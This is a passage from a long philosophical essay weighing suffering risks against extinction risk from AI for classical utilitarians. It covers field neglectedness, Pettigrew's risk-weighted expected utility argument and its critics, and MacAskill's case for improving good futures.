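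In the first section's invented example, extinction had a scale of 1 and the terrible outcome had a badness of 100. Suppose all of that extinction risk comes from AI, so that the 1,000 people are working on it. If both fields were the same size, s-risk work would break even at a 1% probability of the terrible outcome. With 50 people working on s-risks and 1,000 on extinction risk from AI, it would break even at 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

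In that example, the relative size of the two fields lowers the hurdle as much as counting suffering 4.8 times as heavily as happiness would. A classical utilitarian can therefore get the same result without giving suffering extra weight.

The result is only as good as the assumption of equal solvability, however, as the other rows show:

| People working on s-risks | People working on extinction from AI | Solvability of s-risks compared with extinction | Scale s-risks need, compared with extinction | Probability of the terrible outcome needed |
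|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | equal | 1/20 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1,000 | equal | 1/50 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 10,000 | equal | 1/200 | 0.005% |
| 500 | 1,000 | equal | 1/2 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1,000 | a tenth | 1/2 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1,000 | a hundredth | 5 times | 5% |

A hundredfold difference in solvability is plausible. 80,000 Hours suggested, when explaining its definition of solvability, that doubling resources might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100%, but solve only another 1% of a hard one. Nobody has measured where s-risks fall in that range.

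Neglect can't make up for a very low probability either. If the terrible outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, its scale is a hundredth that of extinction. Even with a twentyfold advantage from neglect, s-risk work would be only a fifth as valuable as work on extinction, unless s-risks were also at least five times as solvable.

### Do the first few people achieve anything?

The doubling rule can't hold for the smallest fields. If it did, going from one person to two would solve as much of a problem as going from 500 to 1,000, and the first person would be infinitely valuable.

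A new field may need years of study before anyone finds a useful project. 80,000 Hours notes that work on s-risks has mostly been research into the risks and efforts to recruit more people. It advises newcomers to understand the area well before they try to achieve anything substantive.

Suppose the field needs 500 more person-years of study before it can prevent anything. Fifty people would take 10 years, and 51 would take about 9.8. The extra person brings the first useful project forward by about ten weeks, so the value of adding them depends on whether those ten weeks matter.

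Some evidence suggests that useful projects are already waiting for more capacity. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its *Summer Update 2026* that its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every side at least as well off, was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It had begun testing whether AI models make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and was running a four-week course to find more researchers.

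An organisation that is recruiting has a reason to describe itself as short of people. Even if the shortage is real, the work may not prevent any suffering. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center reported studying when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and warned that many intuitive approaches to s-risks can have unintended consequences. If the available projects do as much harm as good, solvability is zero, and multiplying by twenty for neglectedness makes no difference.

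Exploring a new problem can be worthwhile even if the results will probably be disappointing. 80,000 Hours points out that the people who explore it produce information that helps others decide whether to follow. Suppose ten person-years of exploration have a 10% chance of finding projects that do three times as much good per year as work on preventing extinction. Moving 100 person-years to those projects would then add as much good as up to 200 more person-years of extinction work. The expected gain is 20 person-years, twice the 10 used for exploration. This justifies having a small group test whether the work is promising, but not sending hundreds of people into the field before they find out.

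### Work that people do for other reasons

80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by counting only the resources people intentionally devote to a problem, because counting accidental help proved impractical. This is consistent as long as the accidental help lowers the solvability score, since doubling the number of specialists adds little if other people already do most of the useful work.

Suppose alignment researchers, cooperative AI researchers and people trying to reduce political polarization already do as much to prevent s-risks as 450 specialists would. The next specialist is then effectively the 501st person in the field, and the advantage over a field of 1,000 falls from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

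Nobody knows whether 450 is a reasonable number. 80,000 Hours thinks only some of the AI work it recommends is directly relevant to s-risks, mainly work on how AI systems interact and on preventing errors with extremely bad consequences. Most of the 1,000 people in alignment and control may therefore contribute little to reducing s-risks.

Specialists can also choose projects that nobody else is likely to take up. The Center on Long-Term Risk's two research programmes differ a lot in how likely others are to do similar work. One studies how language models acquire malicious personalities. It grew partly out of the experiment in which training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it hostile, and the Center reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up on that work. The Center also led research on "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask a model to behave badly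 during training so that it doesn't learn to behave that way generally. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time.

This record shows that a small group can find ideas that large companies consider useful, but it also suggests that the companies might have found some of them anyway. Someone who starts working in this area joins many well-funded researchers, even if their own employer has only nine staff.

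The other programme, on safe Pareto improvements, has attracted much less outside interest. Only one of the Center's eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on it, while six worked on personalities. If neglect is the reason for choosing s-risks, it favours work on bargaining over work on hostile chatbots.

But narrowing the problem doesn't create an advantage by itself. Suppose five people work on bargaining between AIs, and that problem accounts for a tenth of the total scale of s-risks. The smaller field makes each person's work ten times as valuable, but the smaller scale makes it a tenth as valuable, so the two effects cancel. Otherwise, anyone could make a problem look urgent by dividing it until only one person was working on each piece.

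### Leaving the work to future people

Baumann argues that if people decades from now will work hard to prevent s-risks, the problem is less neglected than it looks today.

The relevant ratio is then between the total effort each problem will receive before it is too late to help. If s-risks eventually get half as many person-years of work as extinction from AI, their advantage from neglect is only a factor of two, however few people work on them this year.

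Baumann replies that someone has to make sure those future people care. He distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from outcomes that only a minority, who care strongly about animals or artificial minds, would consider bad. Governments and companies have their own reasons to prevent a war between AIs but much less reason to check whether millions of worker programs are suffering, so that suffering is more likely to stay neglected.

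This makes the Center on Long-Term Risk's focus on conflict harder to defend on the grounds that the work is neglected. The Center's best answer is that if an AI can make an early commitment that rules out a peaceful settlement later, people who start work after that commitment will be too late, however many there are.

AI may also do some of the future work. The Center is building a test of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements, as part of an attempt to automate some of the research. If AI can soon do this work, the number of human specialists will be a poor measure of how much gets done. But AI can also do alignment research, and someone still has to decide to use computing power on s-risks.

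### Why so few people do it

A problem can be neglected because people don't know about it, don't care about it, or looked into it and decided their time was better spent elsewhere. The reason matters more to a classical utilitarian than to someone with suffering-focused values.

In *About us*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says its main ethical concern is reducing involuntary suffering. People who agree can explain the neglect simply, by the fact that most others don't share their values. So they can expect some of the best opportunities to remain open.

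Classical utilitarians can't explain the neglect this way when other classical utilitarians choose different work. Some of them know the arguments about s-risks well, and their choices are evidence about how likely s-risks are or how tractable it is to reduce them.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many utilitarians have studied the question carefully. Suppose you start with even odds that s-risk work is promising, and you think half of the utilitarians who studied it carefully would choose it if it were promising, and one in ten would if it weren't. If ten people studied it independently and only one chose it, your confidence should fall from 50% to about 2%. If just one person studied it and chose something else, your confidence should fall only to about 36%.

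The second case may be closer to the truth, since few people have studied s-risks and 80,000 Hours labelled its own profile "exploratory". Many people in AI safety also work on extinction for reasons unrelated to adding up happiness and suffering, so their choices are weak evidence of what a classical utilitarian would conclude after careful study.

The neglect would be a better sign if it arose because people avoid thinking about horrors, as the 2016 explanation holds. Baumann finds this explanation plausible, but he also warns of a bias towards pessimism and a tendency to overestimate one's influence, so he is unsure which way the errors point overall.

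### Rare skills and motivation

Baumann thinks the field might also stay small because few people have both the skills and the motivation for it. Much of the research requires abstract reasoning across several disciplines and a strong drive to work out how best to reduce suffering. He thinks people with both have a comparative advantage in s-risk work, meaning that they give up less by choosing it than others would.

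A classical utilitarian with the right skills can accept this argument. But the motivation Baumann describes is more common among people with suffering-focused values, and they may fill the available jobs. If another applicant would have done the work almost as well, the utilitarian adds only the difference in quality between their work and the other applicant's. They might do more good in a larger field that can't fill its jobs.

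Personal suitability can also outweigh neglect. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in a role that suits them better. Someone who is 100 times as productive in machine-learning research as in abstract strategy should choose the research even if neglect gives strategy a twentyfold advantage. For someone with the opposite talents, the two advantages multiply, favoring strategy by a factor of 2,000.

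### How long the advantage lasts

Between 2022 and 2025, AI safety grew from about 400 full-time equivalents to 1,100. If 50 people worked on s-risks throughout, the ratio of AI safety workers to s-risk workers rose from 8 to 22. It could rise further, because AI safety may soon receive far more money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend between $37 billion and $100 billion a year, although only part of this would go to AI safety.

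If s-risk organisations get a share of that money, their advantage could disappear quickly. Under the doubling rule, a tenfold increase in staff cuts the value of adding one more person to a tenth of what it was. 80,000 Hours says its own list "would need to be totally different" if everyone followed its advice.

The rule also implies an ideal division of people between the two problems. A group does the most good when the last person in each field adds the same amount of good, which happens when the number of people in each is proportional to its scale multiplied by its solvability. Suppose s-risks have a quarter of the scale of extinction from AI and the same solvability. If 50 people work on s-risks and 1,000 on extinction, the next person does five times as much good by joining the s-risk field. But the ideal division of those 1,050 people is 210 on s-risks and 840 on extinction, so a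 classical utilitarian has reason to move only 160 people to s-risks.

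## From 2022: risk aversion without extra weight on suffering

Classical utilitarians usually choose between options by comparing expected values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that their theory doesn't require this. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes, but people choose between gambles, so they also need a rule for handling uncertainty. Someone can count happiness and suffering equally when judging outcomes and still weight bad outcomes by more than their probability when deciding what to do.

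This kind of risk aversion could lead people to put s-risks first even if they have no doubts about classical utilitarianism. It can also lead to the conclusion that people should hasten human extinction, which almost nobody accepts.

### Four possible futures

Pettigrew measures value in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. In his long happy future, ten billion people at a time live like this for a billion years, so it is worth 10¹⁹. In the long miserable future, the same number of people suffer for the same length of time, perhaps as slaves of a small elite. He assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so this future is worth −10¹⁹. The other two possibilities are extinction within a century and a middle category that covers long mediocre futures and shorter happy ones.

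| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² |

Pettigrew grants longtermists that the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. They often point to the great rise in average human wellbeing over the past thousand years.

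He doesn't compare extinction with s-risks, but his numbers make the comparison possible. Removing the whole risk of extinction, and spreading its probability proportionally over the other three futures, raises the expected value by about 10¹². Removing the whole risk of misery also adds about 10¹², although misery is 100,000 times less likely. Halving either risk therefore does about the same good, and by the break-even condition, s-risk work does more good than extinction work if it removes more than 1/100,000 as much probability. Doubling the chance of the happy future adds about 10¹⁴, a hundred times as much as removing either risk.

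Pettigrew compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. (He once writes "one in ten thousand", but his formulas and results use one in 100,000.) A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation loses about as much. For comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life.

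### How risk weighting works

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. "Utility" here means the value of an outcome.

He illustrates it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, 50 species, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

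To calculate a risk-weighted value, one lists the outcomes from worst to best. One starts with the value of the worst and adds each improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability of doing at least that well:

> risk-weighted value = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The worst outcome has value *u*₁, the next worst *u*₂, and so on. The probability of getting at least *u*₂ is *p*₂. The risk function *r* turns each probability into a weight and rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p* raised to a power greater than one, the person is risk-averse.

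With an exponent of 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate, the second reserve is worth 0.5^1.5 × 100, or 35.4 species, so Sheila would rather have a guaranteed 36 species. She would also prefer a guaranteed 72 to an 80% chance of 100, and a guaranteed 4 to a 10% chance of 100.

An exponent of 1.5 is well within the limits Buchak has suggested. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024), Buchak thinks a reasonable person could care about the bottom half of outcomes five times as much as the top half, but not much more. That exponent gives the bottom half only 1.8 times as much weight, and reaching five times would take an exponent of about 2.6.

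### Why survival can look like a bad gamble

An exponent of 1.5 raises the weight of the miserable future from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. It lowers the weight of the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, so most of the effect comes from the lower weight on the happy future. The happy future then adds 3.2 × 10¹¹ to the total, while the miserable one subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². The middling futures add about 10¹¹, which brings the total to −1.1 × 10¹², worse than certain extinction.

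The effect of a small change in probability depends on the slope of the risk function. For *p*^1.5, the slope is 1.5 times the square root of *p*. This is almost exactly 1.5 for avoiding misery, which is nearly certain, but only 0.0047 for reaching the happy future, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Slightly reducing the probability of misery is therefore worth about 316 times as much as raising the probability of the happy future by the same amount, even though the two changes are equally good by expected value.

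| Change | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the risk of extinction | +10¹² | −9 × 10⁹ |
| Remove the risk of misery | +10¹² | +1.5 × 10¹² |
| Double the chance of the happy future | +10¹⁴ | +6 × 10¹¹ |

Preventing extinction does harm here because it also makes the miserable future more likely. For a risk-averse donor, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

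Pettigrew concludes that risk-averse theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers, though not all, to treat this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that a premise is wrong. That premise could be the longtermists' way of valuing outcomes, or the view that only outcomes matter. Pettigrew remains agnostic. He says he wants people to think harder about risk, not to change where they donate.

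### Reducing misery without ending humanity

The donor in this example has only two charities to choose from, and neither tries to make a miserable future less likely without affecting the good ones. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) make this their main reply about extinction in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. Suppose two projects reduce the probability of misery by the same amount, but one replaces misery with extinction and the other with a middling or happy future. The second is better whatever one's attitude to risk, because it leads to better outcomes with the same probability.

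The Quiet End Foundation also prevents misery inefficiently. Raising the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 lowers the probability of misery by only about one in a trillion, and it also makes good futures less likely. With an exponent of 1.5, a targeted project would do as much good if it lowered the probability of misery by 0.6 in a trillion.

Targeted work can restore the case for survival. If the risk of misery disappeared, the risk-weighted value of the future would rise from −1.1 × 10¹² to about +4 × 10¹¹, and preventing extinction would do good again. Cutting the risk by about 60% would be enough to make preventing extinction good. A risk-averse utilitarian who accepts these numbers therefore has a reason to put s-risks first, and to want humanity to survive once that work has succeeded.

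Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider it dangerous as well as counterintuitive to hasten extinction on the grounds that the threat of misery is too hard to remove by other means, since dangers such as totalitarianism can always return. They argue that attempts to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely too. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and realistic alternatives, such as war or a reckless race to build AI, could leave survivors in a much worse world.

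### How much depends on the numbers

Small changes in risk aversion have very large effects in this model:

| Exponent | Guaranteed species worth as much as a 50% chance of 100 | Value of taking probability from misery, relative to adding it to the happy future | Effect of lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | +1 billion |
| 1.2 | 43.5 | 10 | +110 million |
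| 1.4 | 37.9 | 100 | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 35.4 | 316 | −9 million |
| 2 | 25 | 100,000 | −18 million |

Preventing extinction becomes harmful at an exponent of about 1.41. Two people who agree about every outcome and probability, but differ slightly in how they feel about a gamble on birds, could therefore disagree about whether preventing extinction is good, and no evidence about the future could settle which of them is right.

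Pettigrew tested other changes to the model. For exponents of 1.5 or more, his result holds whatever the probability of extinction. It is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. That future might contain great art and science as well as pleasure, and the miserable future might contain nothing equally bad to offset them. With an exponent of 1.5, he finds that the result reverses if such goods make the happy future about 2.5 times as valuable, though working through his numbers gives a factor slightly under 3. With an exponent of 1.6, they would have to make it more than eight times as valuable to reverse the result.

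The result depends mainly on the assumption that the happy future is very unlikely. Suppose instead that its probability is 10% and that of misery is 0.1%, which keeps the ratio at a hundred to one. Preventing extinction then does good at an exponent of 1.5, and even at 2.6, near Buchak's limit. Raising a probability to a power shrinks one in 100,000 far more than one in ten. A risk-averse utilitarian who thinks a wonderful future is fairly likely can therefore still favour survival.

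In the comments on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, Pettigrew's forum version of the paper, one reader doubted that the chance of misery was even one in 10 million. The reader suggested that people whose lives were unbearable might kill themselves, and that rulers with enough control to stop them could just as easily make them blissful. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives are no longer worth living, out of hope, obligation or instinct.

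The reader also asked what would happen if misery were a thousand or a million times less likely. Pettigrew said the result was reasonably sensitive to this, but that greater risk aversion could make up for a lower probability. In his model, it can do so only to a point. At an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction is harmful if the probability of misery is above about 1 in 24 million, and at an exponent of 2 this threshold falls to about 1 in 100 million. Higher exponents barely lower it further, because the middling futures are so likely that even a very cautious person gives them nearly full weight. If misery were a thousand times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, the exponent would have to be in the hundreds for preventing extinction to be harmful.

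### Should utilitarians be averse to risk?

Another reader suspected that Sheila's choice has nothing to do with risk. If she prefers 49 species for certain to a 50% chance of 100, perhaps the second fifty matter less to her than the first. Expected value theory could then explain her choice without a risk function.

Pettigrew replied that this can't explain the Allais paradox, which Mogensen describes with a lottery of 100 tickets. In the first choice, people can have $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They tend to take the certain million. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and they tend to take the chance of $5 million.

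The two choices differ only in 89 of the tickets, which pay $1 million in one choice and nothing in the other, whichever option a person picks. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore choose the same way both times, so no assignment of values to the prizes fits both common preferences. Risk-weighted theory allows both because it gives special importance to the small chance of ending up with nothing when the alternative is a guaranteed $1 million.

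However, people might make these choices because they would regret losing a guaranteed million. Even if the choices are rational for another reason, it doesn't follow that a utilitarian should choose the same way on behalf of others. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) accepts that choosing for oneself differs in an important way from choosing for others, and argues that people should maximize expected welfare when a gamble affects others.

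Part of the appeal of Buchak's theory is that it fits how sensible people treat risk, so the conclusion about extinction is itself an objection to it. A commenter predicted that ordinary people would call it insane to destroy the world over a one in 10 million chance of dystopia when a wonderful future is far more likely. Pettigrew answered that expected value theory is also counterintuitive, since it could favour raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 10¹⁴ over saving a million lives now. In his own model, that increase is worth only 100,000 years of life, much less than a million lives, so the increase would have to be nearer one in 10¹¹. His point still holds with the corrected figure, but it leaves both theories with conclusions that most people reject.

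Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that we should consider the whole series of decisions that each choice belongs to. Suppose Sheila makes 100 trips, and on each she can either see 40 species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. With an exponent of 1.5, she would play safe on any single trip. But playing safe every time gives her 4,000 sightings, while gambling every time gives her 5,000 on average, with less than a 2% chance of fewer than 4,000. Even a fairly cautious person should prefer to gamble every time.

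This works because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many independent trips of similar importance. Humanity has only one long-run future, and the value of every effort to prevent extinction depends on how that future turns out. If it is miserable, a lifetime of other good decisions won't come close to making up for it. Zhao's argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary charity than for decisions about humanity's long-run future.

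A different problem is that the future may not have an expected value at all. Suppose that each doubling in the size of a happy future halves its probability, and that the same is true of miserable futures. Every size then contributes as much as the last, so both totals grow without limit, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities with this kind of result, but that a stronger version of expected value theory can handle them. Risk aversion is a less attractive solution. In the example, an exponent of 1.5 makes the happy total finite but leaves the miserable one infinite, so any future with survivors looks infinitely bad.

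### Caution about what?

On Buchak's theory, if two donations add the same expected value, a risk-averse donor prefers one that works like insurance, making the worst outcomes less likely, to one that works like a lottery ticket, making the best outcomes more likely. S-risk work is a form of insurance, and so is preventing extinction if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But if a miserable future worse than extinction is possible, preventing extinction is partly a gamble, because it could lead to that future.

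This reasoning applies to someone who is cautious about how the world turns out. Many donors are instead cautious about whether their own gift will achieve anything. Such a donor might compare a charity that almost certainly saves a few lives with research that has a one in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. With an exponent of 1.5, that chance gets a weight of about one in 32 billion. Like ignoring tiny probabilities, this form of risk aversion counts against individual work on either risk.

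Apart from being risk-averse, people may also dislike unknown probabilities. Suppose a project lowers the probability of misery by somewhere between zero and two in a billion, and nobody can say which part of the range is more likely. A donor who dislikes this uncertainty may judge the project by a figure near zero and give to a well-tested health charity instead. Since estimates of s-risks are mostly guesses, this attitude could cancel much of the support that risk aversion gives to s-risk work.

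### Whose attitude to risk?

So far, Pettigrew's argument applies only to risk-averse people, but he also offers a stronger version that applies to everyone. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three are too cautious to want to go on. The leader can't consult them, and if she falls, they all fall. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

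He concludes that when a decision could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even someone who doesn't mind risk should choose cautiously for them.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains the case of the climbers. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is.

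They add that today's choices affect which people will exist and how those people will feel about risk. Suppose a woman could have a child now who would be equally likely to have a very happy or very unhappy life, and who would grow up cautious. If she waits, she would have a different child with a reliably satisfactory life, who would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's attitude favours having a child now.

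Mogensen's objection targets utilitarians. He uses the Allais lottery to construct a choice between two options that affect two people. Both people prefer the same option because of their attitudes to risk. But whichever ticket wins, the two options pay out the same two amounts and differ at most in who receives which. If both people benefit equally from money, total welfare is the same either way, so a utilitarian has no reason to choose the option they prefer. Mogensen argues that respecting their attitudes to risk requires choosing it, and that the requirement to respect them must therefore come from a principle outside utilitarianism.

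Pettigrew replied to a draft of Mogensen's paper in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). According to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that utilitarianism determines the values of outcomes but leaves open which risk function to use, and that we have to justify our choice of function to the people it affects. Mogensen answers that if utilitarianism favours no function, a utilitarian should conclude that morality doesn't favour one either. He also argues that we can't calculate a person's risk-weighted welfare if that person exists in only some of the possible outcomes, which is true of almost everyone in the distant future.

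Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. That may not help Pettigrew's case with classical utilitarians, who give no priority to the worst off. The stronger argument therefore depends on ideas they don't accept. The weaker argument avoids these objections because it relies only on the chooser's own attitude to risk, but it gives utilitarians who aren't already risk-averse no reason to become so.

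### Is this extra weight on suffering under another name?

Risk aversion can have the same practical effect as giving suffering extra weight. In Pettigrew's model, someone who maximizes expected value would regret humanity's survival if they counted suffering more than about 100 times as much as happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally would also regret it if they were risk-averse with an exponent of 1.41.

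Risk aversion and extra weight on suffering lead to different valuations when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a future will definitely contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. A risk-averse classical utilitarian values it at 90, as any other classical utilitarian does. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, the same future is worth −900.

Risk aversion can also reduce the weight of suffering. The risk function gives less weight to outcomes that are better overall, and very good outcomes can still contain suffering. In Pettigrew's model, with an exponent of 1.5, removing a unit of suffering from the long happy future is worth only 1/316 as much as it would be under expected value. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for preventing futures worse than extinction but weakens the case for preventing s-risks within mostly happy futures, such as the one in Althaus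 and Gloor's example.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the difference with two planets. Civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia on both, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia on both, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With an exponent of 2, neither gamble is worth taking. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet and then end itself.

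Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30% to 15%, so someone who counts suffering heavily enough to reject these gambles should want humanity to wait. But the risk-weighted value of waiting is −15.5, compared with −2 for ending now. Waiting also halves the chance of a utopia there, from 70% to 35%, and the risk function in this case gives that loss more weight than the reduction in misery.

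## From 2022: the rival case for making good futures better

A classical utilitarian who thinks survival isn't enough could try to make good futures much better instead of focusing on s-risks. William MacAskill has done more than anyone to develop this alternative.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared the best possible future, which he called eutopia, with the worst, anti-eutopia. He thought eutopia was much more likely because people sometimes do things simply because they are good, but rarely do things simply because they are bad. Most large-scale harm, such as the harm on factory farms, is a side effect of something else people want.

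Earlier optimists had made similar points, but this one is strongest when applied to the best and worst possible futures. A future can turn out bad through carelessness, but it would be as bad as possible only if someone worked to make it so. Suppose eutopia is worth +100 and has a 5% chance, while anti-eutopia is worth −100 and has a 0.1% chance. Eutopia then adds 5 to the expected value and anti-eutopia subtracts 0.1. Even if anti-eutopia were ten times as bad, it would subtract only 1.

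### Thirty-six times the scale

In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill turned this interest in the best futures into a set of priorities. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought. The series uses the two-factor model from the first section, in which the value of the future is roughly *S*, the chance of surviving this century, times *F*, the average value of the future if humanity survives.

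MacAskill's main example sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which is close to his own view. Making survival certain would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, since it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 72%, or 36 times as much, since it adds 90 percentage points of value to a future that has an 80% chance of happening. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

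The general formula is:

> scale of the flourishing problem ÷ scale of the survival problem = *S* × (1 − *F*) ÷ [*F* × (1 − *S*)]

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value given survival (*F*) | Flourishing is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

Flourishing has greater scale than survival whenever *S* is higher than *F*. In the discussion thread *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill pointed out that if *F* is 10%, this holds as long as the risk to survival is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as that risk rises.

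These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody expects to do. In the main example, raising *F* by one percentage point is only 8 times as good as raising *S* by one point. The ratio grows to 36 for complete solutions because *F* has 90 points left to gain and *S* has only 20.

### Neglect and tractability

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, because people badly want to avoid dying. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But few would pay anything to make sure their distant descendants put other galaxies to the best use.

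This is a good reason to prefer work on flourishing to work on survival, but it gives little reason to prefer it to work on s-risks. That field is also tiny, with fewer than 50 people working explicitly on s-risks in 2022.

Forethought thinks that if its case fails, the reason is probably low tractability. A company can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, whereas rules on AI rights or the ownership of space need governments to agree. Some people would have selfish reasons to oppose those rules. Many of the decisions also come late in the development of AI, when AIs may do most of the thinking, and early work on them could turn out to be irrelevant.

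Its main reply is that tractability varies less than people expect. Suppose doubling the effort on an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. If another problem is ten times harder, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. Forethought thinks few problems are much harder than that unless nobody has any idea how to solve them.

Anyone who accepts this reply has to apply it to s-risks as well. MacAskill is more pessimistic about them, and notes that many people who worked on s-risks concluded they were "clueless" about what would help. But predicting which policy today leads to the best use of a galaxy seems no easier than predicting which one prevents a war between AIs. If long-range uncertainty counts heavily against one programme, it should count against most of the other.

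### Why a wonderful future may fall far short

The essay *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, supports setting *F* as low as 10%. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They define these values by comparing gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best feasible one if a coin toss between that best future and extinction is better than getting the lesser future for certain.

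They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. Most people would be delighted with it, but its inhabitants might never settle most of the universe. In other futures that seem just as attractive, people might own digital minds and give them much duller lives than those minds could have had. People might also fill space with blissful machines when friendship and achievement matter too, or pursue friendship and achievement when only bliss matters.

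In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A very low score on any one factor therefore makes the product low, however high the others are. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is only 1/32, or about 3%. A future in the top 0.1% has a value of 0.48, so the average future is about 6.5% as valuable.

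MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that society is unlikely to reach the best outcomes unless people deliberately aim for them. They use the image of a narrow target, which Althaus and Gloor had used to recommend avoiding the worst outcomes.

Their model can't produce a future worse than extinction, because none of its factors can be negative. If one factor is instead the balance of happiness over suffering, running from −1 to 1, then half of all futures are worse than extinction and the average value is zero. Doubling another factor, such as population size, then makes the happy futures twice as good and the miserable ones twice as bad, while improving the balance helps in both. The product model therefore depends on MacAskill's separate argument about motives, which is a reason to expect a positive balance more often than a negative one.

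### Views with and without a ceiling

Classical utilitarianism sets no limit on how good the future can be. Two galaxies with equal total happiness are twice as good as one, so a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of the value possible in the galaxies that humanity could affect.

A civilisation could use every galaxy for happy lives and still miss most of the value, because the best experiences may be far more valuable than ordinary good ones. In one survey that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

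They think the worst experiences are likewise far worse than most bad ones. They don't draw this conclusion about s-risks, but if almost nobody produces the best experiences by accident, the same is true of the worst. Worker programs that suffer would then probably suffer far less than the worst-off minds the same computers could run. A classical utilitarian who accepts the narrow-target argument should therefore worry especially about suffering that somebody causes on purpose, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat.

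Some people prefer a view on which the value of happiness has a ceiling, so extra happiness adds less and less once there is a great deal of it. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it changes little in practice, because the universe is probably so large that everything humanity does is a tiny addition. Over such a small range, each unit of happiness adds about the same value.

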